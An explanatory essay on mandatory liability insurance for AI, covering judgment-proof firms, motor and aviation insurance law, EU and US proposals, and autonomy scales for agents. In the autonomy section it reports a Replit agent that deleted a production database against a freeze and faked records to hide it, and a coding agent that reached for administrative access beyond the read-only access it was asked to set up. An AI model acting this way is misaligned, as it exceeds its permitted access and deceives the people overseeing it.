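# Mandatory insurance for AI systems: raising the required cover with autonomy and insuring catastrophic losses

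## What is compulsory liability insurance, and why tie it to autonomy?

Liability insurance pays what a person or company legally owes to others it has harmed. If a driver injures a cyclist and owes damages, for example, the driver's insurer pays them, up to an agreed amount. When this insurance is compulsory, people may not carry out an activity without it. Car insurance is the most familiar example, but the law also requires cover for some other dangerous activities. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for certain uses of artificial intelligence. The duty to insure could fall on the developer, who trains or builds a system, or on the deployer, who puts it to use. No settled scheme of this kind exists for AI in general. One version would raise the required cover with a system's autonomy, meaning how much it may do, and for how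 long, before a human approves or checks it.

### An ordinary claim

Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, imagine a robot that serves plates in a restaurant. If it collapses and ruins the carpet, only the owner's property is damaged, so liability insurance does not apply. If the plates land on a guest, spoiling her dress and burning her skin, the owner may owe her damages, depending on the cause. An owner who ignored the instructions is probably liable. If the software had a design flaw, the guest more likely has a claim against the developer, who then needs the liability insurance.

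Suppose a court orders the owner to pay the guest $400,000. His policy has a *deductible* of $10,000, the part of a loss that he pays himself, so the insurer pays $390,000. The *limit*, the most the insurer will pay, is $1 million. If the court had awarded $1.3 million, the owner would have owed roughly $300,000. Policies also contain *exclusions*, which are kinds of loss the insurer won't cover. If his policy had excluded harm caused by AI, he would have had to pay the whole award himself.

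A limit can apply to a whole year or to a single claim, and a per-claim limit can provide less cover than its name suggests. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits. With a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total, because all 50 suits stem from one event and count as one claim.

In return the owner pays a *premium*, usually once a year. The premium is based on the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. If one such restaurant in 200 has a $400,000 claim each year, the actuarially fair premium is about $2,000. Insurers add their expenses to that and, as Faure and Li note, may add more when they know little about the risk.

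An insurer with a single customer like this would be gambling. With 10,000 of them, it can expect about 50 claims a year and will rarely see fewer than 35 or more than 65. It holds *risk capital*, money beyond what it expects to pay out, for very bad years. Regulators typically want enough to survive a loss that comes once in 200 years, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The insurer can also pass on part of the risk by buying *reinsurance*, which is insurance for insurers.

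The estimate of 50 claims holds only if the accidents are independent. Suppose all 10,000 robots run the same software, and a faulty update makes one in ten of them fall over in the same week. The insurer then faces 1,000 claims worth $400 million, twenty times what it expected for the year. This is *accumulation risk*, the danger that one cause will produce claims on many of an insurer's policies at once.

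### Paying victims, and charging for risk in advance

In *Insuring AI*, Lior (2022) distinguishes two functions of insurance, compensation and prevention. Insurance compensates the burned guest even if the restaurant has no savings. Trout cites some estimates that liability insurers already make 90% of all payments to victims of civil wrongs. Insurance helps prevent harm through the premium, which the owner pays every year whether or not anybody gets hurt, and which should be lower for a safer robot.

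An insurance scheme can compensate victims without encouraging safety. A flat charge on every robot, for example, could pay for victims' losses while giving nobody a reason to buy a safer robot. Compensation also needs supporting arrangements. Faure and Li mention a right for victims to claim directly from the insurer, and a guarantee fund for cases where an AI application caused the damage but nobody can identify which one.

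### The judgment-proof problem

The argument that mandatory insurance prevents harm starts from a gap in ordinary liability law. The threat of a lawsuit ought to make a company careful, but a court cannot collect more than the company has. A party that cannot pay the full damages it could cause is *judgment-proof*. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000.

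In Shavell's model, the socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care, and L is the loss. Suppose a risk-neutral injurer is liable for any harm he causes, however careful he was, but has assets y that are smaller than L. He minimises x + p(x)y, because he can pay at most y in damages. He takes less care the fewer assets he has, and below some level of assets he takes none.

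Suppose an AI company with $1 billion in assets runs a system that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. A precaution costing $30 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%.

| Whose sum | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| The firm, uninsured | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
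| The firm, fully insured, premium follows the risk | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| The firm, fully insured, same premium either way | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |

Spending $30 million to save $50 million is worthwhile for society. But the uninsured firm would itself save only about $5 million, so it does nothing, even if it is neither reckless nor ignorant. A premium that reflects the full risk makes the firm bear the other $45 million as well.

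The cover has to be large. With a required limit of $2 billion, the precaution would save the firm $10 million in premium on top of the $5 million it had at stake anyway. That total of $15 million is half of what the precaution costs. In this example, the firm breaks even only when the limit reaches $5 billion.

Two refinements from the literature help less than one might hope. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so taking the precaution would eliminate the firm's entire $10 million of expected liability. Shavell shows that this strengthens the incentive, but $10 million is still well short of $30 million. The second refinement, which Trout takes from the economist T. Randolph Beard, is that a firm near insolvency pays for safety partly with money that victims would otherwise have received, so safety costs the firm a little less. For a disaster this rare, the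 discount is about $150,000.

Left to itself, the firm would have little reason to buy full cover, which would cost $100 million a year and relieve it of an expected loss of only $10 million. The other $90 million would pay for harm that the firm would never have had to pay for. Shavell proves that a party in this position buys no cover if it is indifferent to risk, and that a risk-averse one buys none if its assets fall below a critical level.

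Lior does not support a comprehensive mandate, and expects most businesses with a significant effect on the public to buy liability insurance anyway because they will probably be sued. That seems right for companies that have substantial assets and face claims of ordinary size. It does not apply to the firm in the table, which has good reason to insure its first billion but little reason to insure the other nine.

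It is less clear how many AI companies resemble that firm. Trout tested the leading ones against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay, but many of the startups plausibly could not. Those judgments rest on 2025 finances, and startups' finances change quickly, so the answer may now be different for some of them. The problem looks clearer among smaller companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls AI legal services a classic judgment-proof case, because early-stage companies with limited funds often provide them. Faure and Li would limit any mandate to uses where serious damage could bankrupt the liable party. They would also accept bank guarantees or pooled funds in place of insurance, so that insurers do not end up deciding which technologies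 may exist.

That worry about who gets shut out applies to any financial requirement. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may keep people with few assets out of activities they should be free to pursue. A premium of $100 million could well close a firm worth $1 billion. Closure is the right result if the firm's expected harm exceeds the value of its work, but society loses something useful if the insurer overcharged because it didn't understand the technology.

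The last row of the table should trouble supporters of a mandate. *Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care because an insurer or the state will bear the loss. If the insurer cannot tell whether the firm took the precaution, it charges the same premium either way, and the firm loses even the $5 million incentive it had before. Shavell's 1986 paper gives the example of a nuclear utility whose insurer cannot judge how well the utility trains its operators. A safety device would be easier to judge because an inspector can look at it. Insurers use tools such as deductibles, inspections and the threat to refuse cover against moral hazard, but researchers disagree about how well these work in practice.

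These calculations also assume that someone knows the chance is 1%. If it is actually 3%, the fair premium is $300 million, and an insurer charging $100 million is charging far too little without realising it. *Calibration failure*, which is not a standard insurance term, here means a loss that arises because a system was less reliable than its maker, its user or its own confidence estimates suggested.

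In insurance, "catastrophic" describes rare losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more, such as the $10 billion loss above. Writers on AI policy often mean something far larger, such as a widespread bioterrorist attack. Trout and colleagues call those losses *societal-scale risks* and set the threshold at about $50 billion, above which they expect virtually no private cover. An insurer who says that catastrophic AI risk is insurable may therefore be talking about a different event from the one an AI researcher fears.

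### Where autonomy comes in

The basic argument for tying cover to autonomy is that autonomy removes the person who would have stopped the accident. If a coding assistant proposes one change at a time for an engineer to approve, the engineer catches most of its mistakes. If it works overnight unsupervised and takes 5,000 actions, with one error in every thousand, there will be about five errors by morning, with later work built on some of them.

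Trout and colleagues describe a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and faked around 4,000 records, which hid the deletion. They also report that the length of tasks agents can finish without human intervention is doubling roughly every four months. Greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as described in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Yoshua Bengio, one of that report's chairs, says in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that more autonomous AI "means less oversight".

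Autonomy also makes it harder to establish who is at fault. After a collision today, a court usually begins with how the driver drove. Weil and colleagues expect that as cars take over the driving, the question will shift towards the design of the vehicle and its algorithms. A robotaxi may have no licensed and insured driver, and so no driver's policy to pay the victim. If the law attaches a policy to the activity instead, the victim can collect from that insurer first, and the insurer can then pursue whoever was at fault.

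So far this shows that a given system in a given job becomes riskier as people stop checking it, but not that autonomous systems are generally more dangerous than others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from a system's capability and where it operates, so a weak system can act freely while a powerful one works under close supervision. Supervision can also fail. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists over-reliance, where people come to trust the tool and stop checking its output closely, as a risk even at the lowest level of autonomy. And more autonomy can mean less harm. Weil and colleagues would consider easing liability rules for self-driving cars that prove safer than human drivers, while tightening them for AI agents.

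Expected harm is roughly the number of actions, times the chance that an action is wrong, times the chance that nobody catches the error, times the damage an uncaught error does. Suppose a system recommends 10,000 drug doses a year, and a doctor must approve each one. The system gets one in a thousand wrong, the doctor misses one error in ten, and each missed error costs $1 million. The expected harm is $1 million a year. Now suppose a program sorts holiday photos with no supervision. It makes a million decisions a year and gets one in a hundred wrong, and each error costs its users $1. Its expected harm is $10,000 a year.

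Without the doctor, the first figure rises to $10 million, which is the strongest argument for tying cover to autonomy. But a rule based on autonomy alone would require more cover for the photo sorter than for the supervised dosing system. The amount has to start from the damage a mistake in the job could do, and then rise or fall with autonomy.

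## Where does the law already require such insurance?

A few legal systems already require insurance for machines that drive or fly themselves. The requirement comes from traffic and aviation law, and almost never depends on how autonomous the machine is. Some of these laws set an *insurance minimum*, the least cover somebody must hold before using the machine. Others set a *liability cap*, the most that victims can recover however large their losses. A higher minimum makes victims more likely to receive the money a court awards them. Courts can award more under a higher cap, but raising the cap does not by itself ensure that anyone can pay.

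### Cars that drive themselves

Germany comes closest to tying a sum to autonomy. Its Road Traffic Act, reproduced on the German traffic-law website Verkehrslexikon, makes a car's keeper, usually the owner, pay for harm the car causes even if nobody was at fault, up to a ceiling. The ceiling is normally €5 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident and €1 million for property damage, but it doubles to €10 million and €2 million when the use of an automated driving function causes the harm. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains the doubling as a response to the higher risk from system faults.

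These figures are liability caps, and the duty to insure comes from a separate statute that also applies to ordinary cars. A 2021 law on autonomous driving extended that duty by requiring the owner's policy to also cover the "technical supervisor", a person who watches a driverless car from outside and can switch it off.

Germany's higher cap of €10 million applies only if the automated function was in use at the time of the accident. If the driver turns it off and then hits a cyclist, the cap is €5 million. This fits the idea that autonomy depends on how a system is used as well as on what it can do. German law distinguishes between cars that need no driver in an approved area and cars whose driver may look away but must take over within seconds of a request, but the cap is €10 million for both.

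If an automated car runs into a crowd and the injury claims come to €40 million, the Act's €10 million cap reduces every claim in the same proportion. Each victim gets a quarter of their claim, compared with an eighth for an ordinary car. Victims who can prove that somebody was at fault may recover more under other laws. The Act sets the same €10 million cap for injuries caused by a dangerous cargo, such as petrol in a tanker.

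Nobody can yet tell whether doubling was the right response, because hardly any of these cars exist. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste report that in April 2026 no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for fully driverless use. Regulators had approved two systems that hand control back to a driver, from Mercedes-Benz and BMW. Both companies announced in early 2026 that they were dropping them because of high costs and low demand.

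California requires a manufacturer to show that it can pay $5 million before it tests an autonomous car on public roads. The state's Vehicle Code, in the version on LegiScan, accepts an insurance policy, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance. With a surety bond, another company promises to pay if the manufacturer doesn't. The bond form from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (2021) covers court judgments for death, injury or property damage. With self-insurance, the manufacturer relies on its own money, so a rich company can meet the requirement without any insurer examining its cars. This secures compensation but gives up any safety benefit that an insurer's scrutiny might have brought.

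The $5 million is a minimum, and a manufacturer that causes $8 million of harm still owes the full $8 million. The amount does not depend on how autonomous the car is. Under *Cal. Code Regs. Tit. 13, § 227.04*, a company needs the same $5 million to test with a safety driver as without one. For cars that have moved beyond testing, Justia's *California Code of Regulations* (2024) also lists one set of options for manufacturers, whether or not their cars need a driver inside. The amount for testing does not depend on the number of cars either. The Vehicle Code sets it per manufacturer, so a company testing five cars needs the same $5 million as a company testing 500.

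China's national rules for road tests, issued in 2021, require accident liability insurance of at least 5 million yuan (around $700,000) per vehicle, or a guarantee letter for the same sum, so the total required does grow with the fleet. Like California's requirement, this is a condition for testing vehicles and not a rule about AI in general.

In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim directly. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anybody was careless. The person in the driver's seat can also claim, whereas an ordinary third-party policy would not pay a driver at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can refuse or reclaim payment in some cases, for example if the policyholder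 knowingly failed to install a safety-critical software update. The required cover is the same as for any other car, which is unlimited for injuries and £1.2 million for property damage.

This arrangement is good for victims because an insurance company with lawyers and engineers, rather than the injured person, has to establish whose fault the crash was. Whether it is also good for safety depends on how often the insurer recovers what it paid. German victims can also claim directly from the car's insurer, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste describe the insurer's attempts to recover the money from the manufacturer as slow and often unsuccessful. The insurer has to prove a specific breach of duty by the manufacturer, and it has limited access to the data that would show one. With so few automated cars on German roads, this account can't be based on many cases of automated driving, but insurers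 would face the same obstacles anywhere.

Suppose faulty driving software costs British motor insurers £10 million a year, and they recover £2 million from the manufacturer. The victims receive everything they are due, but the manufacturer pays only a fifth of the cost of its fault, and ordinary policyholders pay the rest through their premiums. In the terms of the previous section, this compensates victims but does little to prevent harm.

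### Aircraft, by weight

EU Regulation 785/2004 requires aircraft operators to insure against harm to people and property outside the aircraft, and the minimum cover rises through ten bands of maximum take-off mass. The minimum is set in the special drawing right (SDR), an accounting unit of the International Monetary Fund worth roughly $1.40. Cover per accident must be at least 0.75 million SDR for an aircraft under 500 kg, 300 million for an airliner of 78 tonnes, and 700 million, or nearly $1 billion, for an aircraft of 500 tonnes or more. Operators also need cover for each passenger they carry.

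Mass is a practical basis for setting the required cover because a heavier aircraft can generally do more damage when it crashes, and anyone can check the figure. But mass doesn't reflect autonomy, so a 300 kg cargo drone needs about $1 million of cover whether a pilot steers it from the ground or software flies it.

| Rule | Amount | Type | What the amount follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, automated driving | €10 million for injury, €2 million for property | Liability cap | Autonomy, in a single step |
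| California, testing | $5 million per manufacturer | Minimum, by insurance, bond or own assets | The activity |
| China, road tests | 5 million yuan per vehicle | Minimum, by insurance or guarantee | The activity and the number of vehicles |
| Britain, automated cars | Unlimited for injury, £1.2 million for property | Insurance minimum | The activity, as for any car |
| EU, aircraft | 0.75 to 700 million SDR per accident | Insurance minimum | Mass |

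The comparison of the drug-dosing system and the photo sorter suggested that the required cover should be based on the damage a mistake could do, then adjusted for autonomy. Aviation law accounts for potential damage well. German road law attempts to adjust for autonomy, but crudely and with a cap instead of a minimum. None of the rules in the table does both. US rocket-launch licences, which set a figure for each launch, come closer.

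These rules also build on systems that already existed. Cars already had compulsory insurance, licence plates and police to check them, and aircraft already had registers and certified weights. A legislator who wants to insure self-driving cars therefore mostly has to decide who pays first. For a program that can switch from reading contracts to running a purchasing department, there is no register and no obvious equivalent of an aircraft's weight on which to base the required cover.

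### The EU's abandoned mandate

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a regulation on civil liability for AI, and attached a full draft. Operators of "high-risk" AI systems would have been strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, and would have had to hold insurance that matched that liability. The insurance requirement would have applied to the operator who controls the system's use and benefits from it, and to any "backend" operator who keeps supplying data or support and has some control over the risk.

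Parliament's definition of high risk took into account how autonomously a system made decisions, along with the severity and likelihood of the possible harm and the context of use. But the ceilings were the same for every system on the high-risk list, however autonomous it was: €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for property damage and for certain serious non-physical harm that leads to a provable economic loss.

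Those ceilings were low, and they applied to all the victims of one operation of a system together. If a hospital's AI system harmed 100 patients, and a court treated that as one operation, the compulsory policy would have paid them at most €2 million in total, or €20,000 each if split equally. They might also have had other claims, for instance against the manufacturer.

Low limits on cover make a mandate much more likely to work at all, because an insurer can offer a €2 million policy on an unfamiliar risk without endangering itself. But they also remove most of the mandate's effect on large risks. The AI company in the previous section needed $5 billion of cover before a worthwhile precaution paid for itself, so €2 million of cover would have made no noticeable difference to its decision.

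The Commission did not adopt the plan. The AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022 contained neither strict liability nor a duty to insure. The directive would have made fault easier to prove, by giving claimants access to evidence and letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission promised to review later whether strict liability and insurance were necessary. That review will not happen, because the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after announcing in February that it saw no prospect of agreement.

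Europe instead has a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It settles a long argument by defining software as a product, so a manufacturer is liable for harm from defective software without proof of carelessness. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste add that it should lighten the burden of proof where a system's technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to show. That could help motor insurers as well as victims, since an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim. In May 2026, Germany's general bill to carry out the directive was still a ministry draft.

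The directive does not require manufacturers to insure, and unlike Parliament's text it sets no ceiling on liability. A small software company may therefore owe far more than before without being better able to pay, which is the judgment-proof problem again. The directive also leaves out many losses that AI agents cause. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data that people use only for business. The company whose production database the Replit agent deleted would probably have to rely on its contract.

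### What insurers and scholars objected to

Insurance Europe, the federation of Europe's national insurance associations, opposed compulsory insurance for AI during this debate. It argued mainly that AI systems pose risks too varied for one standard policy. Motor insurance can be compulsory because insurers have decades of claims from millions of fairly similar vehicles, but they had few AI claims to use in setting prices. The federation also argued that a mandate would restrict insurers' freedom to fit cover to the customer and could delay new products if the market was not ready to insure them.

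Insurers' opposition to mandatory cover deserves some attention because such a law would force people to buy their product. Insurers do have an interest in opposing it, since they would rather choose their customers than face pressure to accept all of them. But their complaint about the lack of claims is easy to believe, because Germany has had rules for driverless cars since 2021 and no car has a permit under them.

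Faure and Li share many of these worries, but would still accept the limited duty to insure described earlier. For the duty to work, insurers must be able to tell careful customers from careless ones and charge them accordingly. There must also be enough insurers to compete, since a company that has to buy cover from a single seller will pay whatever that seller asks. Finally, cover must be available at the amount the law requires, because otherwise the duty to insure becomes a ban on the activity.

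Insurance Europe's objection is strongest against a mandate covering everything that counts as AI, which few people propose. Parliament's draft applied only to listed high-risk systems, and its low ceilings meant that insurers could probably supply the cover. The draft looks weakest on the first of Faure and Li's conditions, because a fixed €2 million limit doesn't help an insurer find out whether a hospital's system is safe. An insurer that can't find out will charge careful and careless hospitals the same.

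### The United States: an argument about liability

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on *frontier* AI, meaning the most capable models. The laws in California and New York do not require insurance. The Illinois law probably doesn't either, judging by *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

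California's law does not add much liability either. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with companies' liability for harm from their systems. The law that passed, SB 53, does not focus on liability and limits financial penalties to $1 million per violation. Its reporting duties may still help insurers indirectly, because claims histories for frontier models barely exist and a public record of incidents would be a start.

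Weil and Arnold (2025), responding to a draft report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, argued that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. They objected to the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. If a company owes its victims nothing, its insurer owes them nothing, and the fair premium for that risk is zero.

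The Trump administration supports holding AI developers liable for harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks want developers to be financially responsible for the safety of their products. They argue that existing liability law will achieve this better than new rules. On 9 October 2026, a new federal task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Relying on existing law does not oblige developers to insure, because existing law contains no general insurance requirement for AI.

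It is also unclear how much liability existing law imposes. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough, and few precedents settle whether the developer or the deployer pays when an agent causes harm. Until courts decide which of them is liable, legislators don't know whom to require to buy insurance, and insurers have to guess how likely their own customer is to have to pay.

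An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", according to Tech Newsday's April article *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). These harms include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, at least $1 billion of property damage, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protection would apply only if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it focuses on the most serious risks and still lets people and businesses use the technology.

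The AI company from the previous section, with its 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss, may well be careless but not reckless if it skips the $30 million precaution. If it publishes its reports and the shield applies, it owes the victims nothing. Forcing it to buy $10 billion of cover would not help, because the insurer would have almost nothing to pay and no reason to charge less for a safer system. Some conditions of the shield might improve safety by themselves, since a company has to write down what it is doing, but they would not make it pay for a precaution that its reports never promised.

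In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill that uses nearly the same threshold to opposite effect. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make a frontier developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The totals can build up over twelve months, so many small failures can count together. Deployers and users would be exempt from the new liability. Developers who contributed to the same model would be jointly liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them.

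The bill contains no duty to insure. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary, justifies the bill by saying that a single failure could do more harm than any victim, deployer or insurer can absorb. That may be true of the worst cases, but it is a poor reason to leave out insurance for the others. An accident with $1.5 billion of property damage would pass the bill's threshold, and a developer with $500 million could pay for only a third of the damage. Joint liability helps if a richer developer contributed to the model. If the developer trained the model alone, strict liability strengthens the victims' claim, but the company still can't pay it in full.

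One clause might even get in the way of insurance, because it cancels any contract term "requiring a person other than a frontier AI developer to indemnify" a frontier developer for liability under the Act. According to the summary, the clause is meant to stop developers from passing their liability to smaller companies. But a liability policy is also a contract in which someone else agrees to indemnify the developer, and the clause has no exception for insurers. A court would probably read the clause in light of its purpose, but a legislature that wanted developers to hold cover would do better to add the exception.

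The institute's companion bill does not have this problem, because its version of the clause applies only to companies that helped build, distribute or deploy the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It does not require insurance either, but it does contain a scale of autonomy. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether its controls suited the way it operated. A model that works interactively with a person needs approval for each action or output. One that works under supervision needs live monitoring and a way for people to step in. One that acts autonomously within a bounded area needs limits fixed in advance, continued monitoring and a way to halt it. A control that nobody could use under realistic conditions does not protect the developer from liability.

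Under this bill, greater autonomy changes the precautions a developer must take, but the developer still decides how much money is available to pay for harm. This approach could be combined with mandatory insurance. An insurer setting the premium for an agent would want much the same information as the court, but would want it before an accident.

Anthropic has asked for stronger rules on AI companies, including itself. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also called for compulsory risk assessments and for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". These measures would regulate safety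 directly rather than compensate victims, although an insurer would find the test results useful.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed the insurance available, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company also discloses that it has promised to compensate other parties with no upper limit, and that its insurance did not fully pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a loss that did not involve an AI catastrophe.

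The share sale that followed raised $81 billion, about four times the $20 billion liability that Trout used to test the leading companies. If most of that money went to Anthropic, the company is no longer clearly too poor to pay for a disaster of that size. But it may spend the money, since AI companies spend heavily on computing, and none of the American laws and bills described here would require it to keep any available for victims.

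## How can a rule measure an AI system's autonomy?

A useful measure of autonomy would be as hard to dispute as an aircraft's weight. An outsider must be able to check it, because the firm that reports the figure also pays for the insurance and so has a reason to understate it. The measure must change, or at least visibly expire, when the firm updates the software or gives it new permissions. It shouldn't fall just because the firm hires someone to approve the system's actions without reviewing them.

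### Levels, from cars to agents

Engineers have ranked machines by autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment by remote control. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes today's best-known scale, which ranks driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no driver under specified conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere.

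*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, grades the autonomy of AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions for a user. The grade depends on how broad an agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools it can use. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility starts to move towards the developer and the companies that build the model into products. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and the developer bears more of the liability.

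The brief is inconsistent about level 3. In its summary, responsibility already shifts at that level, but in its main text the user stays in charge through level 3 and liability shifts only at levels 4 and 5. Under a mandate, this difference could determine who has to buy the policy. Interface also warns against moving all liability to the developer at level 5, because users who believe they are "off the hook" might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly.

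The comparison with cars has limits, as Interface acknowledges. In Interface's account, British law shifts responsibility starting at about SAE level 3. The law also requires a regulator to authorise a self-driving car before anyone uses it. No such approval exists for agents, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to test an agent's level.

The scale from Feng and colleagues is easier to apply because it depends only on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, they plan the research and the agent suggests search terms. When the user is an observer, the agent writes the entire report, and the user can only read its activity log or switch it off.

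Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body issue *autonomy certificates*. Each certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy and evidence of how it behaves, and the certifier would run its own tests. If the developer later gave the agent a tool for editing databases, the certificate would lapse. This handles updates well, but a product that changes every week would need recertifying every week. They suggest a quicker procedure for minor changes.

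Their proposed test is less suitable for insurance. The certifier first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. If not, the certifier adds human help until it passes, and the amount of help sets the level. But an incompetent agent that needs constant correction would get a low level, even if its owner runs it overnight with nobody watching. An insurer would want to charge that owner more. A law therefore has to grade how a firm runs an agent as well as how much help the agent needs to succeed.

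A statute would also have to name the scale it uses. *Autonomy level 3* means little by itself, because the levels don't correspond across the scales that *Defining AI Agents* compares. On one scale, the AI is a "collaborator" at level 3, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a collaborator at level 2.

Feng and colleagues allow the "user" who approves an agent's actions to be another AI system, so a purchasing agent whose orders a second program approves could be rated level 4 with no person involved. A legislator could prevent this by requiring a human approver, but it is much harder to write a definition that excludes a human who approves everything. Feng and colleagues observe that a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to produce a risky result.

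### Authority instead of levels

*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) treats autonomy as a continuum of delegated authority. Assistive systems such as chatbots, which only produce text or code, are at the bottom. Copilots rank next because they can use tools but need human approval for important decisions. Agents that carry out transactions or change files by themselves rank above copilots, followed by groups of agents that divide work among themselves and, at the top, systems that control physical equipment. The most important distinction is whether a system can make lasting changes outside the conversation. A chatbot's bad advice can also cause a loss, but only if a person acts on it.

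On this view, the useful question for an insurer is what the system may change and who must approve it. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the governance scheme, TGP, records these two matters separately, as what an agent may take part in and how independently it may act. The table illustrates how one model might rank in five jobs.

| How a company uses the model | Feng and colleagues | TGP | Zhu |
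|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a letter when a lawyer asks | Level 1, user as operator | A1, proposes only | Assistive system |
| Prepares payments, and a clerk approves each one | Level 4, user as approver | A2, acts after approval | Tool-enabled copilot |
| Pays invoices up to $5,000 without approval | Level 5, user as observer | A3, acts within set limits | Autonomous digital agent |
| Shares out that work among helper agents | Level 5, user as observer | A4, delegates | Multi-agent system |
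| Moves a warehouse crane, and an operator approves each move | Level 4, user as approver | A2, acts after approval | Cyber-physical agent |

The model is the same in every row, so the rule has to assign a stage to each deployment, not to the model. This complicates a mandate on developers, because a developer with 10,000 business customers may have some in every row and may not know which customers are in which row. It would have to insure for the highest stage its terms allow, or collect reports from its customers on how they deploy the model.

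Zhu's continuum has a weakness, which is that it ranks the crane at the top although an operator approves every move. An insurer may be right to worry more about a crane than about a payment, since a crane can kill someone. But if the required cover is already based on the damage a mistake could do, adjusting it for Zhu's ranking would count the crane's danger twice.

Permissions have the practical advantage that companies already keep records of them. An auditor can look up which accounts an agent has credentials for, and any addition is recorded. Zhu would make logs, approval records and version histories part of the insurance agreement. Still, the recorded permissions may not match those the agent ends up with. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which somebody asked the company's coding agent to set up read-only access to billing.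 The agent tried to use a role with full administrative control instead, and an automated check stopped it.

### Separating failure from harm

None of these rankings includes how often a system fails. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put the expected loss per decision into a formula much like the earlier sum for the drug-dosing system:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

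P(F) is the chance that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs.

Their example is an invented lender whose AI system fails on 3% of loan applications, with an average loss of $50,000 when a failure does harm. If the system decides almost everything itself, they assume that 85% of failures do harm, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275 per application. If staff review the larger loans, they assume that only 15% of failures do harm, and the expected loss is $225 per application.

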